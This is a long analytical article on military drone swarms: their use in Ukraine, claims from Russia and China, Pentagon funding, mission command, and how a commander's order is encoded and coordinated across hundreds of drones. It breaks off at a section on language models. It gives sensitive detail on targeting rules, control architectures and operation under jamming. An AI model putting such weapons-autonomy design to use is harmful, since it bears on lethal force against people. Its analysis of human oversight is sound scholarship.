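# Deploying autonomous drone swarms in mass: setting their objectives and keeping commanders in charge

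## What drone swarms are and how close they are to mass use

A drone swarm is a group of uncrewed vehicles, mostly small aircraft, that share information and adjust to one another, so that people can command the group instead of each machine. A drone may be flown remotely by a pilot watching its camera feed or by onboard software, and many military drones combine the two. Much of the interest in swarms comes from a shortage of people. *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*, an Economist article carried by The Straits Times, reports that even the smallest drone can take up to six people to control and maintain unless it follows a pre-programmed path. Mass deployment means using hundreds or thousands of drones in one operation, and no force can crew that many at six people each. Planners must either fix every route before launch or let software do much of the flying and make some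 of the decisions.

### Many drones in the air, and a swarm

News reports call almost any large drone attack a swarm, and the word then covers three quite different things.

Ten pilots who each steer a drone at the same trench are flying ten separate drones, not a swarm. The pilots may talk by radio, but the drones share no data, and if a pilot is hit, his drone is lost too.

In a light show, by contrast, several hundred drones draw a figure in the sky because each follows a stored path timed to a shared clock. If one fails, it leaves a gap in the figure. Russia's long-range attacks on Ukrainian cities with Shahed drones (called Geran in Russia) are closer to a light show than to a swarm. *Drone Swarms* (2026), a commentary in the Ukrainian military outlet Militarnyi, describes hundreds of aircraft on varied routes and heights, mixed with decoys, which exhaust the defenders by their numbers.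 Planners coordinate such an attack beforehand, and the individual drones generally keep to their assigned routes, though from the ground they can appear to be coordinating with each other.

Drones in a swarm exchange information during the mission and change what they do in response. If one drone is lost, another takes over its target, whereas in a salvo that target would go unstruck unless the planner had sent a spare.

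Swarms vary in how closely their members coordinate. The Economist's article places at the lowest level a simple rule that keeps weapons from all choosing the same target. Britain's Brimstone anti-tank missile has had such a rule for more than twenty years, with the first missile in a salvo taking the highest-priority target and the second taking the next. Nemyx, software from the American firm Auterion, ranks higher. Auterion's chief executive describes drones that message one another, attack in order of priority and automatically reassign a lost drone's target. The highest level is that of starling flocks, which engineers use as their model. Every bird follows simple rules that together produce the flock's movement, without a central brain directing it.

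Specialists disagree about what counts as a drone swarm. In June 2025, in an operation named Spiderweb, Ukraine struck bomber bases with 117 small attack drones it had hidden deep inside Russia. *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, from the British defence institute RUSI, calls the strike "swarm-like" and points to the drones' machine-vision and autopilot software. Militarnyi's commentary denies that the drones acted as a collective and credits eighteen months of human preparation. The second reading fits the definition better, and it shows why a large effect should not be taken as evidence of a swarm.

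### Autonomy, one function at a time

Whether drones coordinate is a separate question from how much each one does without a person. The word "autonomous" means little unless it is clear which function the software performs. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) treats software that guides a weapon over the last stretch to its target, software that runs a whole engagement (the use of force against one target) and software that controls a swarm as separate subjects with separate problems.

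The first function is flight, which means keeping the aircraft level and at the right height and speed. Autopilots have done this for decades without controversy. Navigation is harder in war because jamming blocks satellite positioning. Russia's V2U attack drone gets around this by using a laser altimeter and following the terrain, according to *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, a study for the Washington institute CSIS (Bondar, 2026). A Ukrainian system called Pasika automates only flight and navigation. Its drones find their own way to a set area and circle there, in radio contact with one another, until an operator identifies targets and sends the drones to attack them.

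Search and target recognition come next. The V2U reportedly carries a trained image-recognition network that picks out vehicles, structures and human activity in its camera images by contrast, shape and motion. Picking out objects this way falls far short of understanding what they are or whether it is lawful to attack them.

Autonomy in the attack itself can be narrow, as in Russia's Molniya, a foam-and-plywood attack drone that first cost about $300. The operator finds a target and locks on to it. The software then follows the target as a moving, high-contrast patch in the image, corrects the flight path, and continues the attack if jamming cuts the link. It cannot tell a tank from a tractor. This kind of autonomy is already in mass use. Bondar writes that every Molniya variant in mass production has it, and Russian forces reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2 drones in September 2025.

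Most governments and campaigners use the term autonomous weapon system only for weapons whose software also chooses the target. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) treats the US Department of Defense's definition as the standard one. That definition covers any weapon that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", so some missile interceptors, anti-radar missiles and even landmines have qualified for decades. Britain's defence ministry once used a much stricter definition, counting only systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction" as autonomous, which made it easy to declare that Britain had none. A government's assurance that it fields no autonomous weapons therefore means little unless readers know which definition it is using.

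The human role is usually described as in, on or out of the loop. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each engagement. With a human on the loop, the system acts unless a person stops it. With humans out of the loop, nobody can step in once the weapon is on its way. The American definition of an autonomous weapon includes weapons that a person supervises and can override. The human role can also change during a mission. A Molniya operator is in the loop when he picks the target, but out of it for the last seconds if the link fails.

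### What Ukraine has flown in combat

A September 2025 Wall Street Journal report, republished by To Vima, gives the fullest public account of a swarm in regular combat use. It describes software from Swarmer, a firm founded in Ukraine. A Ukrainian officer told the Journal that his unit had used the software more than a hundred times, typically with three drones. Others had used it with as many as eight, and the company had tested it with twenty-five.

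A common mission sends one reconnaissance drone and two drones carrying small bombs to attack a Russian trench. The operator gives the group a zone to search and the command to engage when it finds an enemy position. The reconnaissance drone maps a route for the bombers, and the software determines which bomber drops its bombs and when. Three people (a planner, an operator and a navigator) run the mission instead of nine. Defense One (2025) reports the same reduction in crew and predicts that future swarms will need no trained pilots, only soldiers who can outline a mission's basic parameters.

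Accounts differ on what the person decides and when. Swarmer told the Journal that a human ultimately decides whether to pull the trigger. Yet on the officer's description, the command to engage might come before anyone has seen the trench, in which case the software would pick the position within a zone that a person picked. Swarmer's Alex Fink told the news agency AFP in May 2026 that either human pilots make the attack by hand or operators select the targets and the drones carry out the attack, in a report carried by blue News' *Ukraine relies on AI-controlled swarms of drones* (2026). He added that the technology could not yet be trusted even with tactical judgements about whether a target matters. The difference between these accounts is large, because approving a target that one has seen is human-in-the-loop control, while approving only a zone comes close to the American definition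 of an autonomous weapon.

Swarms have been slow to scale up. The officer said that at one stage the drones exchanged so much information that they overloaded their network. The software also raises the price of each drone, a drawback for an army that uses them up as fast as Ukraine's. Ukraine's Arms Monitor reports more than 100,000 combat missions with Swarmer's technology since April 2024, but that count does not show how many drones coordinated in each one. Danylo Tsvok, who directs the defence ministry's AI centre, told AFP that swarms were "in the test phase", and the deputy commander-in-chief, Andriy Lebedenko, called the existing projects "not yet large-scale". The Economist's article adds that some Ukrainian analysts think mature swarms of even tens of drones are two or three years away, mainly because the radio networks that link the drones are hard to enlarge. Russian commentators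 described Ukrainian strikes in March 2026 with 300 to 400 drones on a narrow front, but there is no public evidence that those drones were coordinating with one another.

Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, says that drones have killed Russian soldiers with no human involved in the decision to strike. His account describes a single test near the town of Chasiv Yar around mid-2024, in which ten Ukrainian drones cut their communications and searched for targets. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) stresses that the claim depends on his word and that Kyiv has not confirmed it. Officially, Ukraine fields no such systems and bans autonomous targeting of people in the final stage of an attack, although Tom's Hardware reports that officials were discussing with industry how far to relax the rule.

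### Russian practice and Chinese claims

Russia's closest thing to a combat swarm is the V2U drone, first known to have been used in February 2025 in the Sumy region, according to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025). Six or seven fly together at staggered heights. When air defences hit one, the rest scatter and regroup. Bondar judges that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous weapon in the V2U. The best evidence is that the examples Ukraine recovered in October and November 2025 had no modem or other means of reaching an operator, so no one could have steered them after launch or called them back.

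Explanations of how the V2Us coordinate are guesswork. Each drone has distinctive markings on its wings, and Bondar infers, with an explicit caution, that onboard cameras use them to tell the drones apart. In The Economist's more specific account, the colours set the order of attack, and a drone that loses sight of the one ahead may move up out of turn and take the drones following it along.

Bondar also reports that in May 2025 seven V2Us detected a concentration of vehicles and civilians, left their planned mission, circled, and then attacked together. She interprets this as a decision by the group. However, drones recovered that June and July still carried mobile-network modems, so a person may have been involved in the attack.

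Larger Russian claims have less evidence behind them. The manufacturer Kronshtadt has promoted swarms since 2021, including a combat aircraft meant to direct up to ten smaller drones, but Bondar found no public evidence that any reached the field. That absence suggests fairly strongly that none did, because Russia readily tries half-finished systems in combat. In July 2026 TASS's *Russian AI-assisted Geran UAV swarms manage to overload Ukrainian air defenses* relayed an article from the Russian defence ministry's journal. The article claimed that groups of 20 to 30 Gerans had divided the roles of scout, decoy and striker among themselves and overloaded Ukrainian defences by 300 to 400 percent, though it is unclear what that percentage measures. Militarnyi wrote a month later that it knew of no public evidence that Shaheds share out targets or reorganise an attack in flight. Both outlets belong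 to a side in the war, but the burden of proof is on Russia, which made the claim.

The highest reported numbers of drones per operator come from tests in China. On 20 January 2026 the state broadcaster CCTV reported that one soldier could control more than 200 drones in a trial by the military's National University of Defense Technology; Asia Society (2026) and Rediff's *One operator, 200 drones* (2026) both relay the claim. The state electronics company CETC claims one person can control 96 drones, and its engineers said on state television that the drones can finish a mission together "even with zero signal", according to Foreign Policy Research Institute's *China's Civil-Military Drone Fusion* (2026). These claims lack independent confirmation. Even if confirmed, the ratios would prove little, because a light-show operator also runs hundreds of drones from one console. They don't show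 how the 200 drones would behave when the plan breaks down, under jamming and with a tenth of them lost, which matters more.

### The American money

The United States has sought the largest sums. In its budget request for fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026, the Pentagon asked for more than $70 billion for drones and counter-drone weapons, DefenseScoop (2026) reported. Most of it was for one small office, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), which took over Replicator, the Biden administration's programme to buy thousands of drones cheap enough to lose. According to Breaking Defense (2026), DAWG had $225.9 million in fiscal 2026 and requested $54.6 billion for 2027, an increase of about 24,000 percent.

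Only $1 billion of that was in the regular budget. The other $53.6 billion depended on Congress passing a separate bill through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass certain spending measures by simple majority. Defense One's *'A terrible risk'* (2026) reported that in June Senate Republicans called another such bill unlikely. The Senate Appropriations Committee then included $6.2 billion for drones and counter-drone systems in the regular defence bill, with an additional $3 billion for DAWG as part of that sum, according to MeriTalk. If the $3 billion comes on top of the $1 billion, DAWG would have about $4 billion, which is about 7 percent of its request but nearly eighteen times its budget the year before.

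In its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee objected to the funding rather than to drones. It wrote that one-time money gives industry no steady demand to build for, and that the Pentagon had committed only half of the previous reconciliation funds almost a year after Congress passed them. We also can't convert the amount requested into a number of aircraft. Breaking Defense describes the request as research and development money, while MeriTalk describes it as money to expand drone production, and a budget for integrating software buys a very different force from a budget for airframes.

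The swarms used in combat so far are much smaller than those being planned. Groups of three to eight drones have coordinated in combat, with people choosing at least the area and usually the target, while announced plans range from a hundred drones to thousands. The fighting in Ukraine has included both large numbers of drones and drones that coordinate, but not yet large numbers coordinating. RUSI concludes that swarms have appeared in live-fire trials but not "on any meaningful scale" in battle. It also warns against treating their absence from Ukraine as proof that they have no value, and governments' spending suggests that they agree.

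An operator can look at every camera picture from three drones, but glancing at two hundred for one second each takes more than three minutes, and by then the first picture is out of date. Fink's remark that people should remain in control has to mean something different for a group that size, because the choices pilots now make one aircraft at a time would have to be made in advance for the whole group or left to software. This raises the question of what a commander decides when no one can steer each drone.

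## How a commander states an objective

In the spring of 1864, General Ulysses Grant could not steer a distant army through its battles, just as one person today cannot steer two hundred drones. He told the army's commander what he wanted and left the method to him. Modern armies call this mission command. A superior states the result, and the subordinate decides how to achieve it and changes the plan when circumstances change.

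The U.S. Army's *Mission Command* (ADP 6-0, 2019) argues that no one person can know enough to make every important decision in a battle, or keep up with the number of them. Helmuth von Moltke, who became chief of the Prussian general staff in 1857 and promoted mission command there, warned that a commander who keeps intervening multiplies his own tasks until he can no longer do them all.

### An order from one person to another

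On 4 April 1864, Grant wrote to William Sherman asking him to break up the Confederate army under Joseph Johnston, get as far into the enemy's country as he could and damage its resources for war. Grant laid down no plan of campaign and left Sherman "free to execute" the work in his own way, but asked to see Sherman's plan as early as possible. Sherman replied within a week and promised, among other things, to keep Johnston too busy to send troops against Grant or Nathaniel Banks, another Union general. Grant doesn't ask for this in the passages printed in the Army's manual, so Sherman probably inferred it from the purpose of the whole campaign.

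The core of such an order is the commander's intent, a short statement of the operation's purpose, key tasks and desired end state. The purpose is the reason for the operation, stated in terms of what the larger force is trying to do. Key tasks are what the force as a whole must do, such as hold a piece of ground. The end state is the set of conditions the commander wants for the enemy, the ground, the civilians and her own troops when the operation ends. The U.S. Army expects commanders to write the intent themselves, in a paragraph that soldiers two levels down can remember. The intent matters most when the plan fails, because subordinates may then act on their own within the limits it sets.

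The rest of the order gives each unit its task without specifying how to do it. Lines on the map keep units out of one another's way. A boundary, for example, divides one unit's area from its neighbour's, so each knows where it may move and fire without asking. Rules of engagement are the force's own orders on when, where and against whom its members may use force. They can be stricter than the law and can change between operations.

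Before anyone moves, the subordinate gives a back-brief, in which he restates the order and explains his plan, and the commander corrects any misunderstanding. Sherman's letter served the same purpose in writing. *Defining "Soldier Intent" in a Human–Robot Natural Language Interaction Context* (Holder, 2017), a review for the US Army Research Laboratory, lists back-briefs, rehearsals and joint visits to the ground as ways for commanders to check that their intent has been understood.

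The following case, the road order, is an invention, and later sections return to it. A brigade needs six hours to cross a river by a single bridge, and enemy armour can reach the bridge by one road. The brigade commander speaks to an officer who has 240 drones and, for the moment, a pilot for each:

> Enemy armour must not reach the bridge while the brigade is crossing. Keep the road closed to armoured vehicles from 06:00 to 12:00. Two villages and a clinic lie along it, and people are leaving. Expect about 400 civilian vehicles and perhaps 40 armoured ones. Keep the civilians moving if you can. By noon I want the brigade across and the road fit for the villagers to use again. Call me if anything looks wrong.

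### What the officer adds unasked

A commander can keep an order short by relying on what the subordinate already knows. The U.S. Army tells commanders never to repeat what the force commonly understands or already has in its standing procedures, so a well-written order omits most of what the subordinate needs to know to obey it.

The officer uses common sense to fill in some of what the order leaves out. He will not mistake a bank's armoured cash van for the kind of armoured vehicle the commander means, and he will let an ambulance through to the clinic without asking whether it counts as traffic. The law of war also binds him whether or not the order mentions it, so the commander need not write that he may not attack a crew who have climbed out with their hands up.

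A subordinate who has served under a commander can tell whether her "if you can" is a courtesy or a serious demand. Holder calls this kind of knowledge implicit intent, the expectations and values that people absorb through shared service, as opposed to the explicit intent in written orders.

Finally, a subordinate can object to an order. If the map reference puts the road in the wrong valley, or the armoured column turns out to be the brigade's own rearguard, he will call back before acting. The Army uses the term "exceptional information" for important news that nobody listed in advance because nobody foresaw it. Subordinates must report it at once, and they can recognise it only if they understand what the commander is trying to achieve.

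When a subordinate cannot reach the commander and the order no longer fits the situation, doctrine requires him to act within her intent. The Army's example is the night of 9 July 1943, when high winds scattered 3,400 American paratroopers across Sicily. Small groups attacked whatever nearby "happened to look like it belonged to the German or Italian militaries", and the confusion they caused helped the invasion succeed. That phrase would be alarming as an instruction to software, because the choice of targets would depend on how "look like" was defined.

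People do this imperfectly. In a field experiment that Holder describes, Lawrence Shattuck had battalion commanders write orders and company commanders plan from them. He then surprised the company commanders. Either something blocked their task while the larger aim was still achievable, or they had finished early and had to choose what to do next. The battalion commanders judged that only 17 of the 32 responses matched their intent, and that six of those 17 matched it poorly. Pairs who had worked together longer did not do significantly better. Some pairs disagreed about what "delay" meant, and people could also disagree about "closed" in the road order, since it might mean stopping the armour, turning it back or destroying it.

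Practice also lags behind doctrine in the army's daily work. General Stephen Townsend, then head of the Army's training and doctrine command, admitted in the U.S. Army's *TRADOC CG emphasizes the importance of mission command* that many soldiers found mission command "confusing or insincere". An article in War Room, the Army War College's online journal, drew on 52 student research projects and named bureaucracy in garrison as one of the obstacles. A fair comparison for a machine is therefore an officer who often misreads his commander but can usually tell when something has gone badly wrong.

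### A scale of intent and a worked order

The less background people share, the more an order has to spell out. Software has only the background its makers and users give it. Holder did not expect robots to make much use of implicit knowledge in the near term. He wrote that someone would have to turn whatever they needed into rules, and he recognized that this work could cancel out the robot's benefit.

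To show developers how far they had to go, Holder set out seven types of intent in rough order of difficulty:

1. A basic command, such as carrying an object from one point to another.
2. An ambiguous reference, such as "behind the parked car", where the software must work out which car and whose "behind".
3. A condition on how to do the task, such as going somewhere undetected.
4. A goal that the robot must break into tasks, such as searching an area for threats.
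5. A change of task when the situation changes, including work nobody assigned, such as helping a casualty.
6. Instructions from several people, which may conflict.
7. An end state to pursue without regular human input.

Holder thought that only the fourth type and those above it test intent, because in the first three a person has already told the robot what to do. The road order needs at least the fifth type, and the seventh if jamming cuts the drones off. The order also goes beyond the scale because Holder assumed that robots would have no authority to use lethal force. He warned that this authority would demand much more of their reasoning, since they would have to weigh harm to bystanders and decide whether to capture or kill.

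In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) propose extending mission command to machines. They criticise the better-known idea of "meaningful human control", which requires people to have enough understanding, time and power over a weapon to be responsible for what it does. They argue that this kind of control assumes close supervision, which jamming interrupts and which removes the speed advantage of autonomy. Under meaningful human command, a person would state the objective and its purpose, and the machine would work out how to achieve it within set limits.

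In one worked example, a fictional ground vehicle must carry an unconscious soldier to surgery. The vehicle's software offers three routes, which trade speed against the risk of detection, and the commander picks the middle one. He orders the vehicle to take that route and put concealment before speed. It must report at once if its exposure to detection rises above normal limits. If leaving the planned route adds more than 5 percent to the journey time, it must notify him with a recommendation. The vehicle gives a back-brief that confirms the mission, the route and the main constraints.

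On the way, dust makes the vehicle easier to spot, so it slows down, which adds 2 to 3 percent to the journey. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the only workable detour adds 7 percent. The vehicle sends a message, but it fails to arrive, and the vehicle takes the detour without an answer. The commander learns of this partway through and approves. Hepworth and colleagues present this as disciplined initiative, the Army's term for a subordinate's duty to depart from the plan in order to serve the commander's intent.

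The order's wording does not support the story very well. The 5 percent clause applies only when the vehicle leaves the planned route, so the vehicle could follow that route at half speed without triggering it. The clause also requires the vehicle to send a notice but not to wait for permission, yet in the story 5 percent is a limit that the vehicle exceeded. The order does not cover what to do when a notice cannot get through. A human driver would fill these gaps without noticing them, but the fictional vehicle fills them only because it was written to.

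An order to armed machines has to separate preferences, which can be traded off against one another, from constraints, which the system must not break whatever it would gain. An armed drone that relaxed its limits whenever it lost contact would be least restrained when nobody could stop it, and could do much more harm than an ambulance that takes a late detour.

Hepworth and colleagues also use their story to revise a 2020 assessment by Robert Bunker, who judged that shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders and initiative suit machines only in part. They change all four to "yes", with qualifications such as "functionally bounded" for initiative, and leave only mutual trust as a "no". Because the story is fiction, it can illustrate such a relationship but is not evidence that any machine would behave this way. Hepworth and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet measured,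 or even defined, a machine's understanding of a mission.

### The road order as a list of fields

Without the officer and the pilots, the brigade commander's order goes directly to the swarm. The US Army has no settled doctrine for such orders. Richard Creed, who directs its doctrine office, said in Defence Industry Europe's *U.S. Army updates doctrine across force to integrate drone lessons* that most of the past year's work had gone into fielding drones and learning to use them, and that doctrine would follow as units gained experience. The nine fields below, whose entries are invented like the order itself, cover what the officer would have supplied or asked about.

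| Field | Entry for the swarm | Lost with the officer |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Keep enemy armour from the bridge until the brigade has crossed | The ability to drop a task that no longer serves the purpose |
| End state | Brigade across, no enemy armour at the bridge, road open to civilians | The commander's idea of a road that villagers would dare to use |
| Area | The road and a strip on each side, without the villages and the clinic grounds | The reasons for drawing the lines there |
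| Duration | 06:00 to 12:00 | The link between the hours and the crossing |
| Permitted targets | Enemy armoured fighting vehicles on the road, moving towards the bridge | Recognition that a crew has given up or that a column is friendly |
| Prohibitions | No force against people on foot or civilian vehicles, or where it would endanger the villages or clinic | Everything that nobody thought to forbid |
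| Priorities | Prohibitions always hold; then closing the road; then civilian movement; then saving drones | The sense of degree in "if you can" |
| When to ask a person | Doubt about what a vehicle is, or civilians close to a target; no force until an answer comes | Unease about something not on the list |
| When to stop | At noon, on command, when the brigade reports that it is across, or after a set time without contact | Realising that the order has become absurd |

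The entries for duration and stopping show why the purpose needs its own line. If the brigade finishes crossing at ten o'clock, force is no longer needed for the last two hours. The officer would hear the news and stand his pilots down. A swarm with only a time window would carry on until noon, so someone has to write into the order that it stops once the brigade is across, and make sure that the report of the crossing reaches the drones. If the crossing runs late, the swarm will stop at noon with half the brigade still on the wrong bank, unless a person extends the order.

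A strict ranking of priorities cannot express how much of one goal a commander would trade for another. The human order asked the officer to keep civilians moving if he could, and he would have accepted a short delay to them for a large gain in safety at the bridge. Software that ranks the road closure first may hold up every family in both villages for a trivial military gain, while software that ranks civilian movement first could let a tank pass because of one stalled tractor. Even so, stated priorities seem to work better than a dictated plan. In an experiment that Holder reviews, Winner and colleagues compared intent statements that prescribed a course of action with statements that told people how to rank such things as risk and cost. People given the rankings agreed more closely on what the commander meant and adapted better to change. The subjects were all human, so the result is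 only weak evidence about machines.

The rule for when the swarm should ask a person needs a threshold. The expected traffic is 440 vehicles in six hours, or one about every 49 seconds, with ten civilian vehicles for each armoured one. If the swarm asked about every vehicle, many questions would arrive before its supervisor had finished the previous one. If it asked about one in ten, the questions would come about eight minutes apart on average, but the software alone would judge the other 396 vehicles.

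The back-brief changes too. Software can repeat all nine entries without error, but this shows only that it has stored them. Holder distinguishes a listener who repeats the words from one who shows understanding by rephrasing them, and the fictional vehicle's back-brief sounds closer to repetition. The commander would learn more by asking what the swarm would do in awkward cases, such as a cash van, an ambulance with a tank close behind it, or a crossing that ends early. She could then correct the fields before launch.

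### Does intent suit machines?

Matthew Corbett, an Army intelligence officer writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, argues for giving drones a commander's intent, as commanders already do for subordinates who may lose contact. Jamming cuts the link between drone and operator, which leaves a piloted drone useless and an autonomous one stuck with a rigid mission plan. Corbett would therefore load key tasks and an end state into the drone before launch. In his fictional reconnaissance mission, drones that lose their operators use this guidance to continue the search. A drone that finds something flies back towards its operator until the link returns, then reports. Corbett acknowledges that no single military drone yet combines the necessary abilities and that little research has addressed how to translate military intent into machine tasks.

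Shattuck's result also supports his side, because barely half of the human responses matched the intent, which is a modest standard for a swarm to meet. A swarm would at least avoid the disagreement over what "delay" means, since all 240 drones could use the same definition.

A sceptic would reply that Corbett's drones have a list of tasks but no intent. He chooses key tasks because they are the easiest part to translate, and he largely leaves out the purpose, which would let a human subordinate abandon a task that had become pointless. A longer list would cover more cases, but still not the ones nobody listed. Uniformity also carries a risk, because an error in the shared definition affects all 240 drones at once, whereas among 240 pilots somebody would probably have questioned it.

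Since Holder raised doubts about implicit knowledge in 2017, language models have become able to guess much of what a commander leaves out of an order. A plausible guess may still differ from what this commander wants on this road, and people are poor at noticing the difference. Hepworth and colleagues imagine a supply vehicle that follows the platoon sergeant because of a quirk in how its software scores its choices, and soldiers who mistake this for affection. A commander could similarly conclude from a fluent back-brief that the system understands the order when it does not.

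Corbett's approach is convincing for jobs like his search, where a misreading mostly wastes time. For the road order, U.S. Army guidance supports tighter control. Under that guidance, commanders decide how much freedom to give by weighing, among other things, legal and ethical ambiguity, training, trust and shared understanding. Several of these factors weigh against giving much freedom to a swarm operating where civilian vehicles outnumber armoured ones ten to one. The brigade commander should still write her intent first, because her staff need it to fill in the fields and to notice when an entry conflicts with the purpose. She should then check the fields as if they were the only instructions the swarm had.

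## Turning an order into tasks for hundreds of drones

A drone's autopilot accepts commands such as a position, a height and a speed. The nine fields of the road order contain no such commands, so software between the commander and her 240 drones has to work out which drone flies where, and when. The work has five steps: interpret the order, split it into tasks, allocate the tasks to drones, execute them and report back. Each step treats the previous step's output as correct, so an early mistake carries through to all the later steps.

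### From the order to the air

*Human-Friendly Control of Drones and Drone Swarms Using Natural Language* (De Cubber and Doroftei, 2026), from Belgium's Royal Military Academy, describes such a chain for single drones and small swarms. The paper presents a design without test results. An operator says or types a short command, such as "send two drones to patrol the perimeter". Software turns it into a record of the task, place, time and any limits the operator stated, and avoids assuming what the operator left out. It can choose only from task types that engineers have prepared.

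The software then expands the record into a plan. A single drone might fly to the area, fly an observation pattern, and then hold its position or return. For several drones, simple rules divide the area into parts or give each drone an observation point. Before takeoff, the software checks that the drones are capable of the task and that the plan keeps them a safe distance apart and outside no-fly zones. The operator can read a summary of the plan before it starts and can change or abort the mission later.

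Nobody could do this by hand for an order as large as the road one. Suppose the road is 12 kilometres long and each drone can watch it for one hour in three, spending the other two travelling and charging. Then 80 of the 240 drones are on watch at any moment. Sixty of them can give each kilometre five watchers, and the other 20 can relay radio messages or fill gaps. Six hours contain 480 one-hour turns, so a fresh drone has to start a turn every 45 seconds on average. A planner could write that timetable the day before, but she couldn't rewrite it in time if thirty drones failed to start.

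Allocation also needs a definition of a good plan. Sautenkov, Yaqoot and colleagues (2026), in *UAV-SwarmAgent*, built an experimental search system for up to five simulated drones. Their mission ends when the last drone gets home, so the software keeps the longest route as short as it can. It takes the most distant point first and gives it to the drone whose round trip would still be shortest with that point added, then repeats this for the next point. When the drones searched 30 maps for a burning building, the average flight took 505 seconds with one drone and 363 with five. A simple formula fits the results, where N is the number of drones:

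> flight time ≈ 332 + 174 ÷ N seconds

The 332 seconds are mostly the journey out and back, which every drone has to make. Only the remaining 174 seconds shrink as more drones share the work. If the formula held far beyond the five drones it was based on, 240 drones would finish about 34 seconds sooner than five. More drones help with the road order differently, by keeping the whole road under watch for six hours. Its allocator should therefore minimise gaps in the watch, since the time of the last landing hardly matters. The commander's order doesn't mention either quantity, so somebody has to choose which to minimise for her.

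The software must filter what it reports to the commander. If 80 drones each sent their position once a second, they would produce about 1.7 million messages in six hours. The commander needs perhaps a dozen facts from all this data, such as that one stretch of road has gone unwatched for two minutes. For this reason, De Cubber and Doroftei want progress reported in terms of the mission instead of as raw readings from each aircraft.

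### Three ways to write down a task

The road order keeps the clinic grounds outside the swarm's area. Engineers can write that rule in several forms, which differ in how easily a person can read them and in what a computer can check.

A menu of rehearsed group behaviours is the easiest for a commander to use. Scharre (2015), in *Commanding the Swarm*, suggested that a controller might tell a swarm to disperse, gather or encircle something. For the road order, the operator would select "watch road section" and fill in the section, the height and the areas to avoid. The clinic rule is one of these entries:

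> Watch road section: 7. Height: 100 metres. Keep out of: clinic grounds.

Crews can predict a behaviour they have practised because they know what it looks like in the air. But the rule covers only behaviours with such an entry. If "return to base" has none, a drone with a low battery may fly home straight over the clinic.

A behaviour tree is a branching list of conditions and actions that the drone's software runs through again and again, often several times a second. A "sequence" carries out its items in order and stops if one fails. A "fallback" tries its items in order until one works. The clinic rule could look like this:

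```
Fallback
    Sequence
        Condition: the next leg stays outside the clinic grounds
        Action:    fly the next leg
    Action: hold position and report
```

If the next leg would cross the grounds, the condition fails, the sequence stops, and the fallback moves on to holding and reporting. An engineer can trace every path through the tree on paper. The order of the items matters, because if the two lines of the sequence were swapped, the drone would fly the leg before checking it.

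Temporal logic, a mathematical notation for statements about time, drops the instructions and keeps only the rule. In the formula below, G means "at every moment" and ¬ means "not":

> G ¬clinic

The drone must never be in the clinic grounds, whatever behaviour it is carrying out, including the flight home. The notation can also express deadlines, such as "report within 60 seconds of losing a watcher", and waiting. The road order forbids force while the software doubts what a vehicle is, until a person answers:

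> G (doubt → (¬force W answer))

The arrow means "if, then", and W means "until, if ever", so the ban stays in place if jamming blocks the answer. The more common operator U also means "until" but requires the answer to arrive eventually, which no drone can guarantee.

A computer can use formulas of this kind to test a plan against every rule, and sometimes to prove that a controller cannot break one. Majeed and Majid (2026) admit in *CommandSwarm* that their system, which writes behaviour trees, offers no such proof of safety during the mission. Even when a proof is possible, it covers only the software's model of the world. If a drone's navigation is wrong by 100 metres, the formula can remain true in that model while the aircraft is over the clinic. A formula also doesn't specify how to watch a road, so a swarm would still need behaviours or trees to do the work and could use the formulas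 to check them.

### Four ways to coordinate a swarm

A plan that is good at 06:00 can be out of date by 06:10, so the swarm needs a way to change it. Scharre, an American defence analyst and former army ranger, distinguished four ways of coordinating a swarm, from the most centralised to the least. Two events in the road order show how each affects the commander's control. At 09:20 a drone watching the seventh kilometre crashes. At 10:00 the brigade finishes crossing early, and the commander wants the swarm to stop.

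Under central control, every drone reports to one planner, which gives each drone its own task. The planner picks a replacement for the crashed drone, and the commander can see on a screen which one it will be. Her stop order needs to reach only the planner, which passes it on. This is the most predictable arrangement and the easiest to redirect, as long as the radio works. But it needs the most radio capacity, and Scharre warns that detailed central plans can break down when a battle changes quickly.

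Hierarchical control puts a leader over each group, for example one for the watchers on each kilometre, and a higher controller over the leaders. If the seventh group loses a drone, it closes the gap itself. The commander knows it will do this but may not know which drone it will use. To stop the swarm, she has to reach all twelve leaders, and if one is out of contact, its group will keep working. Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’* (2026) describes Swarm Forge, a small American experiment in which one lead drone directed three others against three simulated tanks. The narrator of the Pentagon's video said that the lead drone would identify what to hit, but Auterion, which supplied the software, said that a human operator had designated the targets.

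When drones coordinate by consensus, they vote or hold an auction. Spare drones could bid for the empty place according to their distance and battery charge, and the best bid would win. The messages are short, so a weak radio network can carry them. A commander who knows the bidding rule can predict roughly what sort of drone will win. She redirects the swarm by changing the tasks on offer, but the change spreads from drone to drone, so for a while some may follow the new order and others the old one.

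Emergent coordination needs no assignments. Each drone reacts to its neighbours, as birds in a flock do. If every watcher tries to stay midway between the drones on either side, they close the gap at the seventh kilometre without exchanging messages. An enemy therefore has no messages to jam and no central controller to capture. The commander can predict the general spacing but not what any one drone will do, and Scharre accepts that this could make such a swarm harder to control. The commander can steer the swarm by changing the drones' rules, but she may have no channel for sending a stop order, so the drones must carry the conditions for stopping from the start.

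Scharre thought the best swarm would switch between methods, using radio when capacity was available and deciding locally when it was not. That would keep the swarm working under jamming, but the commander would be less able to predict its behaviour just when she could no longer see it. De Cubber and Doroftei prefer explicit assignments to emergent behaviour because an operator can follow them. For the road order, hierarchical control looks like the best compromise, since the road divides naturally into sections and a stop order has to reach only a few leaders. Every drone should still carry the noon deadline and the limit on how long it may operate without contact.

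### Language models as translators

Writing trees and formulas takes an engineer, and a commander in the field may not have one. Large language models, the software behind chatbots, can write them from ordinary speech. Three projects from 2026 tested how well this works, all in simulation and on civil or abstract tasks, such as finding a fire or forming a star shape.

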